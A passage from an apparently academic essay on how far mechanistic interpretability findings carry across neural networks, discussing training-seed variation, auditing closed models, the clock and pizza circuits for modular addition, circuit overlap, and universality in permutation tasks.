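which is cheaper whenever $p > C/(F+C)$. With He and colleagues' totals, that threshold is about 4%. The figure is rough, because the totals cover many models and tasks and a failed check may cost more than a successful one. Still, a researcher could think the universality hypothesis mostly false and be right to start from known circuits anyway. Methods that predict a target's circuit from a source's could lower the cost further.

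A circuit is easier to find when researchers already know what to look for. Several different circuits in the same network can pass the same test, so researchers who look only for the first network's circuit may find it and miss another that a fresh search would have revealed. If this happened repeatedly, networks would seem more alike than they are. A fairer check would also test at least one rival explanation in the new network, or run a fresh search in a few networks for comparison.

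It is also unclear what counts as a new network. Steel discusses interventions that change the causal structure of the system they act on, using an example from the anthropologist James Scott. An irrigation project let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one, and at first nearly everyone gained. But landowners now had to harvest quickly, and they found it better to rent combine harvesters than to hire field workers. This hurt poorer villagers' wages and weakened customs, such as feasts and harvest bonuses, that landowners had used to keep workers loyal. An accurate account of the village economy before the project would have been a poor guide to it afterwards.

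Fine-tuning can change a network's mechanisms. If a developer uses an account of a mechanism to train away a fault, the account may no longer describe the network afterward. Anyone who holds that a mechanism must be checked in each new network should therefore check it again after each substantial round of training.

### Could automation replace generalising?

Checking each new network would be practical only if software did most of the checking. Trott considers the objection that generalisation would then be unnecessary, because nobody needs to guess what a new network contains if automated methods can quickly find its circuits.

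Trott gives two replies. The first is that a theory of which findings generalise is an account of what makes two networks alike or different, so having one would be a sign of progress in the field. The second is that automation would produce a huge number of results about individual networks, and researchers would need a vocabulary to compare and interpret them.

These are good replies for someone who wants general knowledge, but they leave much of the view intact for an auditor of a single system, who could run the automated search on that system and ignore other networks. Even the auditor would have to generalise from the prompts tested to the ones users will type, because the search finds a circuit on a particular set of prompts, and circuits found on one variant of a task often fail on another.

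The auditor must also trust the software. Developers can test a circuit-finding method on networks whose mechanisms they already know, but using it on an unfamiliar network assumes that it works there too, which is another extrapolation. Direct tests on the new network can remove some of the risk. If the software identifies three heads as enough to produce a behaviour, the auditor can check this by intervening on those heads, regardless of how the software found them. A claim about what the heads compute would be much harder to check.

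### Targets that outsiders cannot open

None of this helps outsiders with a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, because they can only send prompts and read the replies. The developer's own staff can look inside, so their problem is still the resources that checking takes. Outsiders are in much the same position as toxicologists with human patients, but are worse off in one respect because they have no equivalent of human cells in a dish.

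Researchers can still test a closed model for the behaviour that a mechanism would lead them to expect, such as GPT-2 small's errors on sentences that repeat both names, but these tests can rarely settle whether the model uses that mechanism. If the model makes the same errors, that is some evidence for a similar circuit, though the lobster simulations showed that many different circuits can produce the same pattern of output. If the errors don't appear, the model is less likely to rely on that circuit alone, but it may still have the circuit and correct its errors elsewhere.

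Outsiders can also ask the developer's staff, who are the counterpart of Khosrowi's local experts, what they have found inside the model. Khosrowi's warning about incentives to misreport applies here too, since a developer may gain from a reassuring answer. An outside auditor with temporary access to the weights would be a better source, but the developer would have to agree to that access.

Some claims are about networks that don't exist yet, such as next year's models. Even the developer can't inspect these, so anyone making claims about them has to rely on what is known about the training recipe and the networks it tends to produce.

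## The view that general claims need a sample of training runs

On the fourth view, a general claim about networks is a claim about a training process. Each trained network is one sample from the many that the process could have produced, so learning what the process tends to produce requires running it more than once.

### A model and the procedure behind it

The distinction between a trained model and the procedure that produced it comes from work on BERT, which Google released as a single set of weights and which thousands of papers then discussed. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky et al., 2021) pointed out that experiments on those weights support conclusions about one model, which it calls the artifact. Those conclusions may not hold for the procedure, which includes the architecture, the training data, the method of choosing starting weights and the objective. To study the procedure,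 the team trained BERT 25 times with different starting weights and data orders. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips.

To test for gender bias, they used the 25 networks in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to, and measured how closely the systems' errors followed the real proportions of men and women in 60 occupations. Accuracy stayed at about 63%, but the correlation with the real proportions ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the seed. Someone with only one of these networks might have accurately reported almost no bias or a great deal of it, depending on which network they had.

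A claim about the procedure concerns an average over seeds. If $L(s)$ is what a researcher measures in the network with seed $s$, the quantity of interest is

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{S}[L(S)]$$

Sellam and colleagues meant $L(s)$ to measure performance, but it can also record whether a network contains a certain circuit, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. $\theta$ is then the share of runs that produce the circuit.

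An estimate of $\theta$ can be wrong because there are too few seeds or too few test items. Sellam and colleagues account for both by randomly redrawing the seeds and the items many times and measuring how much the average changes. This mattered when they compared two ways of reducing the bias with sentences whose pronouns they had swapped. Training from scratch seemed to work better than a short spell of extra training, leaving a correlation of 0.19 rather than 0.26. When they redrew only the seeds, the difference looked convincing (p = 0.005). When they also redrew the test items, which were occupations, the p-value rose to 0.13. A researcher who looked for a circuit in many seeds but always used the same few sentence templates could be overconfident in the same way.

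### Noise or signal

Biderman and colleagues argue that anyone who studies a phenomenon across seeds has already decided what needs explaining. Averaging over seeds treats the differences between them as noise, but those differences are signal to someone who wants to know why a particular network fails on a certain prompt. Either choice can be reasonable, but Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers usually make it without saying so.

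Biderman and colleagues use the example of data attribution, which tries to identify the training examples most responsible for a behaviour. Some methods estimate what would happen if one reshuffled the data and trained again. Others keep the actual run fixed and estimate how much each example contributed to this model. The results can differ because examples that come late in training have more influence, and Biderman and colleagues report that papers often confuse the two questions. A circuit claim can be ambiguous in the same way. "Name mover heads produce the answer" could describe GPT-2 small, including its accidental features, or it could describe what OpenAI's recipe usually produces.

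Biderman and colleagues favour studying the training process, because an account of how training produces a behaviour applies to any model that results from that training. Some sceptics think training is too random for such a theory. Biderman and colleagues reply that thermodynamics and genetics use statistics to deal successfully with random processes. That seems right in principle, but a gas contains an astronomical number of molecules, while interpretability researchers rarely have as many as ten training runs with different random seeds.

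### What counting runs can establish

It is possible to calculate how much ten seeds, or one, can show. Suppose a share $\theta$ of the runs of some recipe produce a mechanism. The chance that $n$ independent runs all produce it is $\theta^n$. If the mechanism does appear in all $n$, a researcher can rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, any $\theta$ for which this would have happened less than 5% of the time. The lower limit on $\theta$ is therefore

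$$0.05^{1/n}$$

| Independent runs, all with the mechanism | Lower limit on its share of runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 0.90 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

One run provides almost no evidence by this standard, because it is compatible with a circuit that training produces only one time in fifteen. A single exception also lowers the limit substantially, from 0.74 with ten successes in ten runs to 0.61 with nine.

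The calculation assumes only that the runs are independent. With further assumptions, a single success supports a much stronger conclusion. A researcher who began by thinking every share equally likely can then be 95% sure that the share is above 0.22, and one who accepts Davies and Russell's all-or-none rule can conclude that it is 1.

Even the figure of 0.05 is too high for most circuit research, because researchers usually describe a circuit after finding it in the first network. That network was bound to contain the circuit, so only networks examined afterwards test the general claim. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), for example, the main study looked in two Pythia networks for attention heads that help settle the meaning of ambiguous words, and a second study repeated the analysis on nine more seeds of the smaller network.

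A sample must also represent some population. The available language models are not a random sample of the possible ones, but a researcher can choose random seeds for one architecture trained on the same data, and Trott calls these seeds arguably the simplest possible population. In Norton's terms, the random choice is the fact that warrants generalizing from the sample. Ten candles from one factory were not chosen at random from all beeswax, so they lack this warrant as evidence about beeswax. Random seeds warrant conclusions only about that architecture and training data, so thirty such runs may support a claim about transformers in general little better than one run does.

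### Correlation and mechanism

Counting shows how often a mechanism appears, and experiments inside a network show how it works. Medicine has a similar pair of methods, clinical trials and laboratory research, and philosophers of medicine have argued at length about how to combine them. In *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine*, Williamson (2019) defends a thesis that he and Federica Russo proposed in 2007. They hold that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires establishing both that the cause and effect are correlated, even after allowing for other factors that might explain the correlation, and that some mechanism links them and can account for the correlation.

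Statistical evidence and evidence of a mechanism can each prevent mistakes that the other allows. Two large studies found that certain cancers were more common among people who spent the most time on mobile phones, but the International Agency for Research on Cancer did not consider causation established, partly because the evidence for a mechanism was weak and chance or bias could explain the results. Knowing a mechanism can also mislead. The pathologist Nikolai Anitschkow showed that cholesterol in the diet damages rabbits' arteries, and that humans have the same mechanism. But rats on such a diet did not develop the disease, so some species apparently have a second mechanism that cancels the first, and the same might have been true of humans.

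Strong evidence of one kind can also make up for thin evidence of the other. When doctors began oxygenating the blood of certain newborn babies outside the body, survival rose from about 20% to about 80%, and the doctors understood in detail why the treatment worked. Williamson argues that this evidence was already enough. Researchers still ran at least five randomised trials, in which babies in the control groups died.

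The word "normally" allows for exceptions, such as cases where a second cause would have produced the effect anyway. For example, removing an attention head that has a backup may change nothing.

How the thesis applies to networks depends on the claim being made. If the claim is that a circuit produces a behaviour in networks from some recipe, the mechanism is the circuit, and its correlation with the behaviour has to hold across training runs, which varying the prompts given to one network cannot show. Biderman and colleagues describe a suitable experiment by a different Li and colleagues (2025), who trained hundreds of small models and found that certain attention patterns were correlated with certain behaviours on unfamiliar inputs. If the claim is that the recipe produces the circuit, the relevant mechanism is whatever happens during training to build it, so knowing how the finished circuit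 works is not enough.

One critic, Jeremy Howick, objects that doctors accepted aspirin and general anaesthesia on the strength of comparative studies, without knowing how they worked. Williamson questions the history but accepts that trials alone can sometimes be enough. He explains that the thesis requires evidence that a mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details, and that enough good trials can provide this evidence by ruling out other explanations of a correlation. This answers Howick but makes the thesis less demanding. A neural network computes its output, so some mechanism always exists, and the dispute in interpretability is about which one. The thesis would therefore require almost nothing in the case of neural networks.

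A more useful criticism comes from the social sciences. Runhardt (2022), in *Limits to evidential pluralism*, discusses researchers who study rare events by tracing the process in every known case. Dale Copeland, for example, examined 40 conflicts and crises between great powers since 1790. He found that economic interdependence played a role in 30 of them, and that 26 of those showed signs of the mechanism he had proposed. Runhardt uses the term "mechanistic generality" for claims that the same mechanism operates in all or most cases. Statistical studies instead estimate an average effect, and she argues that they add nothing once someone has traced every case properly.

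An average effect across training runs can hide differences between networks. Suppose that ablating the name-copying heads lowers accuracy by an average of 40 percentage points across ten seeds. Accuracy might drop by 40 points in every network, or by 80 points in five of them and not at all in the rest. Only the first result would suggest that the networks work alike. A researcher therefore has to examine each network and count how many contain the mechanism.

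Runhardt's conclusion that statistics are redundant does not carry over to claims about a training recipe. She accepts that a study of every ceasefire since 1940 need not support any conclusion about future ones. Most of the runs covered by a claim about a recipe have never been carried out, so researchers cannot trace every case and have to infer from the runs they examined to the others. The philosopher François Claveau faced a related difficulty when he argued that evidence of mechanisms can be enough without a correlation. According to Runhardt, Williamson and Yafeng Shan replied that his evidence came from only a few countries, and that he still had to show that the mechanisms extended to others.

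### When developers train a model only once

The largest difficulty for this view is that repeated runs are scarce. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) uses one run per configuration in its main experiments because of computing costs, with three seeds for just one 3-billion-parameter configuration. Other researchers have trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds but, as of 2025, had not released them. Repeats matter because results can differ substantially between runs. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) reports an image network for which three seeds gave three different patterns of explainability, and eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model in *Physics of Language Models* (2025) varied greatly in benchmark accuracy.

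The objection doesn't apply to someone who only wants to know about one large model, since a claim about that model doesn't need a sample of training runs. For those who want to know about training recipes, there are some partial answers to it.

One way to get a sample of training runs is to use smaller models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine seeds to the existing one at each of five sizes of the Pythia models. They say that computing costs limited them to models with 410 million parameters or fewer. If all ten networks of one size contain a circuit, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on the share of training runs at that size that produce it is 0.74. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) varied the data as well, training 1,050 models from 25 datasets, at 14 sizes, with three seeds each, but completed all three runs only at the largest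 size, 1 billion parameters. At the other sizes, they stopped the second and third runs after a quarter of the planned computing. Repeated runs of larger models are beginning to appear. According to the model card for Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the open Delphi suite has several seeds at its larger training budgets, and its largest model has 25 billion parameters.

Using small models to learn about large ones is a further extrapolation. Magnusson and colleagues compared pairs of datasets by training models of 150 million parameters on them. They found that the dataset that gave the better model at that size also gave the better 1-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. This result is encouraging, but it concerns benchmark scores, and two models can get similar scores in different ways.

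Checkpoints, the copies of a network that developers save during training, let researchers watch a mechanism form, which can change how they interpret it. Biderman and colleagues give the example of neurons that respond to only one class of image. These neurons seemed promising for interpretation until researchers found that they harmed performance and were left over from an early stage of training. But all the checkpoints from one run count as only one run in a sample of training runs.

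It might seem cheaper to take one half-trained network and finish its training several times. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested this on small models that predict text one byte at a time. They continued training from a shared checkpoint with the remaining data in different orders, and measured how much the resulting networks disagreed in their predictions. Compared with fully independent runs, the share of disagreement lost was roughly

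$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

where $b/T$ is the fraction of training that the networks share. Branching halfway loses about 63% of the disagreement. Ten such branches cost as much as five and a half full runs, so the saving is 45%. Branching after a fortieth of the training loses only about 17%, but then the saving is about 2%. These figures concern predictions, and mechanisms might diverge more or less than predictions do. Still, branches that share half their training are a poor substitute for independent runs, and if they all contain the same circuit, the reason may be that it had formed before they separated.

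The remaining answer is to intervene on training itself. If researchers change one part of the training setup and the mechanism appears earlier, later or not at all, they learn something about why it forms. Olsson and colleagues did this when they altered an architecture to make induction easier. Biderman and colleagues describe a similar experiment on grammar by Chen and colleagues (2024). Language models suddenly develop internal structure that reflects syntax, and soon afterwards get better at grammar. Chen and colleagues changed when the structure appeared and confirmed that it helped cause the improvement.

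Such experiments need fewer runs than a plain count, but usually more than one for each version of the recipe, since two runs may differ because of their seeds. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) examines this in models that researchers have trained to have a known trait, to test whether interpretability methods can find it. Changing how the models were trained affected the interpretability methods' success far more than shuffling the data did. However, the repeated runs started from the same base model, so they may understate how much fully independent runs would vary.

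Sellam and colleagues recommend comparing pairs of networks from the same seed where possible, one with the change and one without. In their study, bias correlations ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 before the extra training and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it. The ranges overlap, so someone comparing one network from each group could easily have concluded that the training increased the correlation. Within pairs, the training reduced the correlation for most seeds, by 0.16 on average. Sellam and colleagues suggest the same design for testing whether removing attention heads harms performance, which would make the ablation evidence about the training recipe and not just about one network.

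## When two networks count as having the same mechanism

To count how many training runs produce a mechanism, a researcher has to decide what two networks must share to have the same mechanism. Researchers disagree about universality partly because they disagree about this choice.

### What might have to match

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, distinguish four levels at which two networks can be alike:

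- Function: they give the same outputs, such as the same next-token predictions.
- Algorithm: they reach those outputs by the same steps. Two transformers might both sort strings correctly but use different sorting algorithms.
- Represented information: both keep track of the same thing, such as how far into the text each token is.
- Components: individual parts do the same specialised job. For example, both networks might have a neuron that responds to French text.

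Gurnee and colleagues, who themselves compare individual neurons across seeds, add that likeness at any of these levels is usually a matter of degree.

Trott proposes five axes, modelled on the ways neuroscientists compare cells in different brains. Take the imaginary "noun phrase heads" again. A second network's heads might match them in:

- function, if removing them changes behaviour in the same way;
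- position, if they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth in a network with more layers;
- time of development, if both sets appear after about 2 billion tokens of training;
- relations, if both take their input from previous-token heads;
- place in weight space, if their weights form a similar geometric arrangement.

Trott treats having the same function as the minimum requirement for two networks to share a mechanism. Induction heads match across networks on the first four axes, and Trott knows of no study that has checked the fifth.

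Function and relations help define a mechanism, while position and timing are better treated as clues to whether two mechanisms are the same. Two heads could form in the same layer at the same point in training and do unrelated things, and heads that form at different times could do the same job.

### Two ways to add on a clock

The most detailed debate over whether two networks share a mechanism concerns modular addition, which is addition that wraps round at some number $p$. Hours on a clock work this way with $p = 12$, so $10 + 3 = 1$. Small networks can learn the task perfectly, and the mathematics is simple enough for researchers to compare the networks' methods exactly.

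Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the possible sums with $p = 113$. They found that it used an algorithm that researchers now call the clock:

1. Place each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$. The whole number $k$, called the frequency, sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are.
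2. Add the two angles, using $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$ and the matching formula for the sine.
3. Give each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is right.

On a single circle with $k = 1$, the right answer would score 1 and a wrong answer one step away would score 0.998. The network used five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which widened this gap. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance.

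Step 2 requires multiplying something computed from $a$ by something computed from $b$. Attention can do this because it multiplies information by weights that depend on the input. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used $p = 59$ and compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention was fixed so that it could only add its two inputs. The second network also learned to give the right answers, by a method the paper calls the pizza.

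A pizza network starts with the same circles but then takes the point halfway between the two numbers:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. The midpoint of 0 and 1 also lies at 15°, but near the edge, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 lies at 195°, on the opposite side. All three pairs add up to 1 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the line determines the answer. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives that answer, since twice 15° and twice 195° both come to 30°, the position of 1. A network can roughly double an angle $t$ without multiplying, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and absolute values are easy for an ordinary network layer to compute.

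The two methods give the possible answers almost the same scores:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c) \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Pairs of directly opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, all have the centre as their midpoint, although their sums differ. When $p$ is prime, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the sums of near-opposites are still hard to tell apart. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the pizza network's circles, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

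The formulas therefore make different predictions about a trained network, which Zhong and colleagues tested. In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores from each isolated circle, and the clock formula for about 75%. They then trained many networks that differed in how much attention could respond to the input. As attention became more responsive, the networks' method changed quite sharply from pizza to clock, and in wider networks the change came at a higher level of responsiveness. Zhong and colleagues suspected that some networks used both methods at once, on different circles.

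### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clock and pizza are two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract algorithm. They had looked like a counterexample to universality because small changes to the training setup had produced a different algorithm for the same task.

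McCracken and colleagues start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each fact leaves several candidates, but only 10 satisfies both. A neuron can narrow down the possible answers in a similar way. If sums wrap round at 66, a neuron whose activity is a wave of frequency 11 responds equally to all numbers with the same remainder on division by 6. If they wrap round at 67, which is prime, no exact groups of this kind exist, but the neuron still responds strongly to some numbers and weakly to others. McCracken and colleagues call the numbers it responds to strongly an approximate coset. On their account, each frequency narrows the answer to such a set, and combining several frequencies leaves one number.

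The account makes a quantitative prediction. With $m$ randomly chosen frequencies, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

where $n$ is the number at which sums wrap round. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, four frequencies are enough for $n = 59$ and eight for $n = 5{,}900$. The number of frequencies in trained clock and pizza networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of $n$. McCracken and colleagues could also replace neurons with fitted waves, across many training settings, without reducing accuracy. One kind of network behaved differently. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding (the step that turns each number into a list of values) learned about $n/2$ frequencies, which is 29 for $n = 59$. Whether these count as the same algorithm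 depends on whether using few frequencies is part of it.

In a follow-up by much the same group, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both, the inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency formed a flat disc, as the midpoint method predicts. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that pure clocks do not arise in practice and that both kinds of network do nearly the same thing.

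How close two networks are to having the same mechanism depends on the measure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recorded which pair of numbers activates each neuron most, across hundreds of networks. By this measure, networks with fixed and with ordinary attention were 0.03 apart, while both were 0.17 to 0.20 from networks that receive the two numbers side by side. Zhong and colleagues had proposed another measure, which compares how sensitive the output is to each of the two inputs. By their measure, networks with fixed and with ordinary attention were 0.77 apart, and the third type was 1.24 to 1.35 from them. All these differences were statistically significant. With ordinary attention, a few neurons also responded directly to the sum, so these networks do perform some of the multiplication that the clock requires.

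The verdict on the two kinds of network changes with what has to match:

| What has to match | Networks with ordinary and with fixed attention |
|---|---|
| Outputs | The same |
| Arrangement of the input numbers | The same where both use circles |
| How the two numbers are combined | Different according to Zhong and colleagues, nearly the same according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| Overall strategy | The same according to McCracken and colleagues |
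| What attention does | Different: only ordinary attention can multiply |

Not every network that learns modular addition arranges the numbers in a circle, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circles a robust regularity across studies of the task. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained passed their test for circular arrangements. The test was strict, but other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves and still reached perfect accuracy.

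Two networks can seem to have different mechanisms only because of how researchers analyse them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a network doing modular multiplication adds on a clock, like a network doing modular addition. The numbers it adds are exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. Multiplication had seemed to need a messier algorithm than addition because the networks appeared to use every frequency. The paper attributes this to analysing multiplication with waves suited to addition, and finds only a few frequencies once the numbers are ordered by exponent.

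### Different parts, same computation

Researchers often compare circuits in language models by listing the connections each contains. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this can mislead badly, even within one network. They gave Pythia models a copying task. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. They sorted the words into four bands by how common they were in the training data and looked for a separate circuit for each band.

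Three repetitions in each of five models, for each band and for a control condition that mixed the bands, gave 75 circuits. The search method starts with all the connections in a network and removes each one that makes little difference to the output. The circuits looked specialised, since they differed between bands and were larger for rare words.

But when Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the other bands, they found no reliable sign that it worked better on its own band. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also left the computation intact. A smaller set of tests on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are", showed the same pattern. The circuits probably differ because several connections are interchangeable, and tiny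 differences in the prompts determine which ones the search keeps.

To check that their tests could find a difference in function if one existed, Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue: copy from the prompt, or ignore it and answer from memory. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules, and the same tests detected a difference in function in those models. The tests on copying could still have missed an advantage of less than one to three percentage points, or a specialisation at particular positions in the text.

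They also found that the usual way of evaluating circuits hides much of this variation. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, including those the search discarded. Keeping these connections raised the apparent accuracy of some circuits by up to 85 percentage points. So two researchers could agree that a list of heads is sufficient while knowing little about which connections between those heads matter.

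Even when two networks contain identical information, a method for reading one may not work on the other without a translation. Many researchers describe a network's activations with a dictionary of features, each a direction in activation space. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) applied dictionaries trained on one Pythia-70m seed to other seeds. By a common measure, 98% of the features in one seed had a counterpart in another, yet the dictionary reconstructed the second network's activations worse than guessing their average would have.

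McCann then applied a single rotation, fitted to one batch of text, to all of the second network's activations. The same dictionary now worked almost as well as it had on its own network. The rotations looked random, which makes sense because training doesn't fix what each direction in the running list represents. A rotation leaves all distances and angles unchanged, so it can work only if the two sets of activations already have nearly the same shape.

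This is good evidence that the seeds represent much the same information, but weaker evidence that they process it in the same way. In a two-layer toy model that tracks nested brackets, McCann used the effect of removing each part of one seed to predict the effect of removing the corresponding part of another. The correlations were 0.52 to 0.69, far below the 0.99 McCann had set as the standard for a match.

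### How much circuits vary within one network

Copying is a simple task, and circuits for other tasks vary more with the prompt. The earlier finding that circuits often fail on other variants of their own task comes from 136 pairs of variants in three models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* counts a failure only when the drop in performance exceeds the test's random variation. In 43 pairs (32%), each circuit worked on the other's variant. In 86 pairs only one of them did, and in 7 neither did. Individual circuits therefore carried over to the other variant 63% of the time.

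Transfer depended heavily on the task. All nine pairs transferred both ways for sequence completion, which resembles the copying task that Makou and colleagues used, but only 3 of 21 did for indirect-object identification. In a Qwen model that had to recall which object was in which box, a circuit found on questions about the first object recovered 93% of the model's performance on those questions but only 27% on questions about the eighth. This gap seems to reflect a real difference in how the model handles the two versions of the task.

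Combining the prompts doesn't solve the problem, because a single circuit that passes its test can contain two mechanisms. When the study mixed two unrelated tasks, arithmetic and recalling the contents of boxes, the search returned one circuit that recovered 92% of performance on the first and 70% on the second. Yet the circuit found for each task separately was nearly useless on the other.

These results provide a baseline that comparisons between networks usually lack. Pairs of circuits that worked on each other's variants had a median overlap of 0.54 (the connections they share divided by all the connections in either), while two random circuits of that size would overlap by about 0.03. If someone managed to match up the components of two separately trained networks and found an overlap of 0.5, that would be no reason to think the mechanisms differ, because interchangeable circuits within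 one network overlap about as much. An overlap of 0.1 would be stronger evidence of a difference, though one would still have to rule out redundancy.

A fair comparison would therefore mean extracting circuits several times from each network, using the same method and the same sets of prompts, and checking whether circuits from different networks differ more than circuits from the same one. Overlap alone shouldn't decide whether two networks share a mechanism, because pairs that transferred in only one direction had a median overlap of 0.55, slightly more than pairs that transferred in both. A better test is whether the description of one network's circuit predicts the effects of interventions in the other, compared with how well it predicts them on new prompts in the first.

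### Does everything match if the description is vague enough?

A sceptic could say that McCracken and colleagues restored universality by describing the networks less precisely. "Adds the two numbers" is true of every network that does the task, but it only restates the task. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues come close to restating the task when they discuss networks that receive the two numbers side by side. These networks form a different shape from the others, but the paper still counts them as universal because all the networks approximate the same map, from a pair of angles to their sum. Once the numbers are on circles, that map is modular addition. The substantive part of the claim is that networks use circles and reach the sum through one of two closely related shapes.

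Under a coarser description, networks match more often, but finding out which solution a network uses gives less information. Suppose each network uses one of four equally common solutions. Two random networks then match a quarter of the time, and identifying a network's solution gives 2 bits of information. If a coarser description merges the solutions into two pairs, networks match half the time and identifying the pair gives 1 bit. If it merges all four, networks always match and examining another one gives 0 bits.

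Even so, a description that fits every trained network may still be informative if a network could do the task without fitting it. For example, a network could store all 3,481 sums for $p = 59$ in a table, without using any waves. The approximate-coset account rules that out, and it predicts how the number of frequencies grows.

Abstract accounts can also turn out false. According to McCracken and colleagues, an earlier paper proposed a single algorithm for both modular addition and combining permutations. Other researchers trained networks on permutations under identical conditions and found that the networks used a different algorithm. McCracken and colleagues now conjecture that approximate cosets will explain both tasks and everything in between, but they have not tested the intermediate cases.

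The worry is more serious when researchers choose the level of description after seeing the results. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the level as a hypothesis and revising it to find what stays the same across networks. They point to circuits whose overall algorithm persists while the heads that carry it out change. This is a sensible way to discover a mechanism. But if a researcher keeps moving to a coarser description until it fits all ten networks, the fit is no longer evidence of universality, because the search would have continued until it found one that did. The researcher should then test the chosen description on networks that played no part in choosing it, and on some that it should not fit, as Makou and colleagues did with their two-rule models.

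The right level depends on how someone wants to use the finding. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing whether its scores depend on the distance between the two numbers, as in the pizza formula. The approximate-coset account leaves that out. Reusing a feature dictionary or a monitoring tool that reads activations requires that the two networks represent the same information and that a rotation lines them up, but they don't have to use the same algorithm. Someone looking for a known circuit in a new network can use relative depth and connections to other heads as a guide. An engineer who wants to disable a mechanism needs to know the exact components in that network, including any backups, however well the algorithm generalises.

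## Whether retraining with the same recipe gives the same mechanism

Retraining a network with only a new random seed is about the smallest change that produces a different network. If a mechanism disappears after that change, researchers have little reason to expect it in a network of another size or family. Several teams have run this test, and whether they found the same mechanism depended a good deal on which aspect of it they compared.

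### Combining permutations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on a family of tasks that includes modular addition. One task uses the 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. The network receives two permutations, $a$ and $b$, and must output the single permutation $ab$ that has the same effect as doing both in turn.

Their explanation uses representations in the mathematician's sense. A representation $\rho$ assigns a square matrix to each permutation, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two permutations. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the networks work like this:

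1. Look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them, which gives $\rho(ab)$.
3. Give each possible answer $c$ the score $\mathrm{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1})$. Here $c^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes $c$, and tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. No answer scores higher than the right one.

A network can use any combination of six nontrivial basic representations and add up their scores. The simplest, called sign, assigns 1 to a permutation that takes an even number of swaps and −1 to one that takes an odd number. This rules out half the answers but gives the other 60 the same score. Another, called standard, uses four-by-four matrices and can pick out the right answer on its own. Its score is one less than the number of objects that $ab$ and $c$ put in the same place, so the right answer scores 4 and the best wrong answer scores 2.

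Over 50 seeds, the networks most often used two representations, typically sign and standard. Some used more, and three other representations appeared less often. The remaining one, which uses six-by-six matrices, never appeared, so its rate is below about 6% of runs at 95% confidence. The networks learned their representations in different orders, although they consistently learned sign first. Chughtai and colleagues also trained four seeds on each of seven tasks of this kind, in two architectures, and concluded that every network used the same algorithm. They took these results as evidence for the weak form of universality and against the strong form.

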